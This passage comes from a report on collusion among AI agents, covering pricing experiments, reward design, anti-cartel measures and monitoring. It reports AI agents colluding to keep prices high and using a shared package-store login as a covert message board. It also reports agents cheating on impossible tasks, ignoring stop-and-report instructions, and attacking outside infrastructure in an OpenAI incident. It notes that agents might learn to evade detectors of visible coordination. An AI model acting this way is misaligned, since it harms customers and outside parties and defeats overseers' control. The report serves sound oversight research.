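| **A language model and a fixed Q-learning program** | 2% |
| **A language model and a Q-learning program that kept learning** | 8% |
| **Three patient sellers** | 36% |
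| **Four patient sellers** | 11% |
| **Five patient sellers** | 3% |

Adding sellers eventually made collusion harder, although three sellers kept prices higher than two did. Differences between the sellers lowered prices only when they interfered with coordination. When the models differed in size, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed high.

### Who receives the reward

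A designer who wants less unintended cooperation can reward agents individually, but this may also remove cooperation that the task needs. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes two simulated chefs with separate rewards. The pair learned to work together when the chef that supplied an ingredient shared the credit for placing it. When only the chef that placed it got credit, their return fell by more than 65 points, to about 0.4.

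Team rewards preserve this kind of cooperation, but they also reinforce collusion if the reward ignores losses to outsiders. In Calvano's simulated market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raised the sellers' joint profit by 22.9 and cost customers 38.8. Suppose the sellers' joint reward fell by a fraction f of the customers' loss. The move would then lower their reward if

f > 22.9 ÷ 38.8 = 0.59

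So the designer does not have to give the customers' loss full weight, but must be able to measure it. In a simulation, the designer can calculate the loss from the demand formula, but in most real tasks nobody has a complete list of the people who might lose.

### What agents can read and write

Agents cannot exchange notes if none of them can write anything that another can read. OpenAI had given many separate runs the same login for the store of software packages, and that login was enough to create the first message board without any security flaw. An agent only has to read from the store to install a package, but it has to write there to leave a note, so designers can often give agents the access a task needs without the access that creates a channel.

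Restricting agents' information can also weaken collusion that involves no messages. In the market run by Keppo and colleagues, a seller with less information about past prices could not reliably tell when its rival had undercut it, so it could not credibly threaten to retaliate.

These restrictions also prevent useful work. Anthropic's agents found far more security flaws with a shared forum than without one, although they used more text. Honest agents in Vaid's experiments warned others against cheating, which they could not have done without a way to communicate. A shared channel that people can inspect preserves these benefits better than complete isolation, though agents can also use it to copy one another's bad behavior.

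### Whether agents meet again

Ending repeated encounters removes the prospect of future cooperation. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, language models cooperated far less in one-shot games than in repeated games with a fixed partner. A designer can achieve a similar effect by reassigning partners, or by hiding identities so that agents cannot recognise past partners.

However, honest agents lose the same incentive. A buyer's agent that never deals with the same supplier twice cannot reward good service with another order, and one that cannot identify the supplier cannot warn others about it. Anonymity also makes it harder for overseers to find out which agent did what.

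One-off encounters also would not have prevented everything that happened in 2026, because the agents on the public wiki and the volunteers on OpenAI's message board helped others who could not return the favour. Such encounters remove reciprocity as a reason to cooperate, but a shared record or a habit from earlier training can still produce cooperation.

### Shared weights and varied partners

A common proposal for preventing collusion is to use models from several companies, since copies of one model may make the same choices and mistakes. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using cheap models from four companies in a market with four sellers. Lee ran each mix of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and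 DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, but only because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost customers.

Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion because it started with the highest prices and kept them high, while adding Claude tended to reduce it because Claude followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixing models can therefore help, but a developer has to test the particular mix.

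Training with varied partners can also lead agents to cooperate, as it did in the experiment by Weis and colleagues. Keppo's results seem to conflict with this, probably because the agents differed in what they could learn. Keppo's language model and Q-learning program could not interpret each other's prices, but the agents in Weis's experiment had learned to work out how each new partner behaved. Rotating partners may break up an existing arrangement while also training agents to form new ones more quickly.

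Mixing models also has drawbacks. The developer has to maintain several systems, some of which may be less capable, and agents built on different models may misunderstand one another. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a checker, which is more useful when its mistakes are independent of those made by the agents it checks, than for a team that has to build one program together.

### Impossible tasks

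Removing impossible tasks would take away one of the main reasons OpenAI's agents looked for help. It would also make honest successes a larger share of what agents can copy, which would make it harder for a cheat to spread.

But developers often cannot tell an impossible task from a very difficult one. Some of the ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved might still be solvable. Other tasks become impossible by accident. In one of the earliest cases OpenAI describes, a spreadsheet task depended on online files the agent could not reach. A test without hard tasks also cannot measure the limits of a model's ability or show how an agent behaves when it gets stuck, as it sometimes will in real use.

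Developers could also reward an agent for admitting that it cannot finish. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns nothing and an honest admission earns g. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of cheating successfully does better to admit defeat only if g is above 0.5. But the same reward would lead it to give up on any legitimate task that it had less than a 50 per cent chance of solving. If cheating is less likely to succeed, g can be smaller, and the agent will abandon fewer difficult tasks. Simply instructing an agent to stop and report is weaker, since most of Vaid's agents ignored such an instruction after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

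### Lessons from laws against cartels

Governments have long experience of dealing with collusion among people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, January 2026) sorts the measures governments use into five groups and proposes an equivalent of each for AI agents.

| Measure | Human example | Possible equivalent for AI agents | Main difficulty |
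|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Fines, bans from public contracts | Lower reward, fewer tools, exclusion | Identifying who or what was responsible |
| **Leniency** | Immunity for the first firm to confess | A reward for the first agent to report | False reports, and agents that don't know they are colluding |
| **Auditing** | Checks for suspicious patterns in bids | Checks of recorded actions and messages | Similar training can look like coordination |
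| **Market design** | Sealed bids, easier entry for new firms | One-off encounters, delayed information | Loss of useful cooperation |
| **Governance** | Independent monitors, staff rotation | Separate developers and overseers, gradual release, human power to stop agents | Too many interactions for people to review |

Leniency for companies that report their own cartels has worked against human collusion. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. With AI agents, there may be no agreement to reveal, because two pricing programs can keep prices high without either one representing an agreement.

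Attribution is difficult for a similar reason. Investigators can often trace a human cartel to particular meetings and people, but collusion between AI agents may result from how two models, their prompts and their training interact. Punishing the agent whose conduct looks worst may also miss the one that benefits most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini led prices upwards but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged slightly less and took more customers.

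Copying makes sanctions even weaker. If a platform bans an agent, its owner can start a copy under another name or alter the model slightly and call it new. Idowu and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for deciding when a modified agent counts as a different one. A ban also does little to deter an agent whose run is about to end. Penalties are more likely to work if they change the weights that later runs will use or cost the owner money.

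Some experimental evidence suggests that enforcement can reduce collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two sellers chose how much of each product to supply. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs when there were no rules against it. A separate system that detected signs of collusion in public market data and imposed penalties reduced this to 5.6 per cent. Prohibiting collusion in the sellers' instructions did not reliably reduce it.

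Warning agents that someone would monitor them has also generally reduced collusion only slightly, and in one case was followed by more of it, according to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). The paper argues that agents should need certification before they make market decisions. Keppo and colleagues did find that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, but a developer would have to test whether a particular model obeys them when collusion is profitable.

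Enforcement worked in the simulation because the system had data on the whole market and a benchmark for competitive behaviour. Outside a simulation, overseers often lack that benchmark. If they penalise every sign of coordination, agents may also stop cooperating in ways that benefit everyone.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first acted to contain the agents. After discovering the incident, it blocked outgoing network connections from the affected research environment and removed the package store that the agents had used as a message board. On 25 July 2026 it stopped all training and use of the research model most involved, along with models derived from it.

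OpenAI then announced longer-term changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response. It is isolating high-risk agents in separate virtual machines behind additional network barriers, and restricting or replacing services that many runs share. It has also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its training and testing. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

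OpenAI is adding reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour to its reinforcement learning, along with more training for situations where agents receive messages from unverified sources. It is also setting thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during training. It is developing formal escalation rules for behaviours that now include unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.

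These changes address the shared channel more directly than the habit of using it. Isolation does not remove the habit from a model's weights. The additional training might, but OpenAI has not published results showing whether it does. Penalising visible coordination could also teach agents to avoid only the forms that the reward model detects. To test this, OpenAI could place the retrained agents in environments with kinds of shared storage absent from their training.

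OpenAI also found that test conditions matter. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions used in its coding product reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the level seen with the simpler instructions it uses to evaluate research models. This is reassuring about the product, but much less so about the research environments where the incident took place.

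### What to measure in a population

Overseers could weight each variant's rate of misbehaviour by how often people run it. They could also track whether variants that misbehave more are becoming more common. In the two-variant example, overseers who measured the covariance between rule-breaking and number of successors would have found the problem after one round, while the average was still below the limit.

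A developer could test how other agents affect an agent's behaviour by giving it the same task alone, among copies of itself and among different models. Replacing some of the agents partway through would show whether a pattern depends on particular partners, which is also one of the tests for a group-level goal. Developers also need to test checkers, for example by giving them identical work labelled with the names of different model families. A checker is not independent if it is more lenient when the work is labelled as coming from its own family.

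Messages alone are not enough to tell whether agents are colluding. *Colosseum* (2026) studies agents that are supposed to maximise a joint reward, and combines ratings of their messages with measures based on their actions and on each agent's share of the reward. For example, a team's messages may look innocent while two members each gain 5 points and the team's total falls by 20, which means the other members have lost 30 points between them. Relying on messages can also produce false alarms, because agents may discuss a secret plan that they never carry out.

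Looking at who gains and who loses is also the best way to tell collusion from useful cooperation. OpenAI describes communication between agents as "not inherently problematic", and its models still need to divide work and exchange results. Too little cooperation can also be dangerous. Anthropic's agents shut down one another's processes when each had a different task, and Cassel and colleagues note that a group can cause harm because every member leaves a problem to someone else. An overseer should ask whether the coordination harmed anyone outside the group or broke a rule, and whether the agents would have done the task as well without it.

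Even a fairly accurate detector will raise many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of groups collude, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those groups and 5 per cent of the others. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged groups are colluding. Automatically penalising every flagged group would mostly punish harmless teamwork and, in training, would teach agents to avoid such teamwork. It is better to examine flagged groups more closely and penalise them only if the overseer can identify the harm or the broken rule. If the possible harm is severe, as it was when agents began attacking another company, the overseer should pause the agents before investigating.
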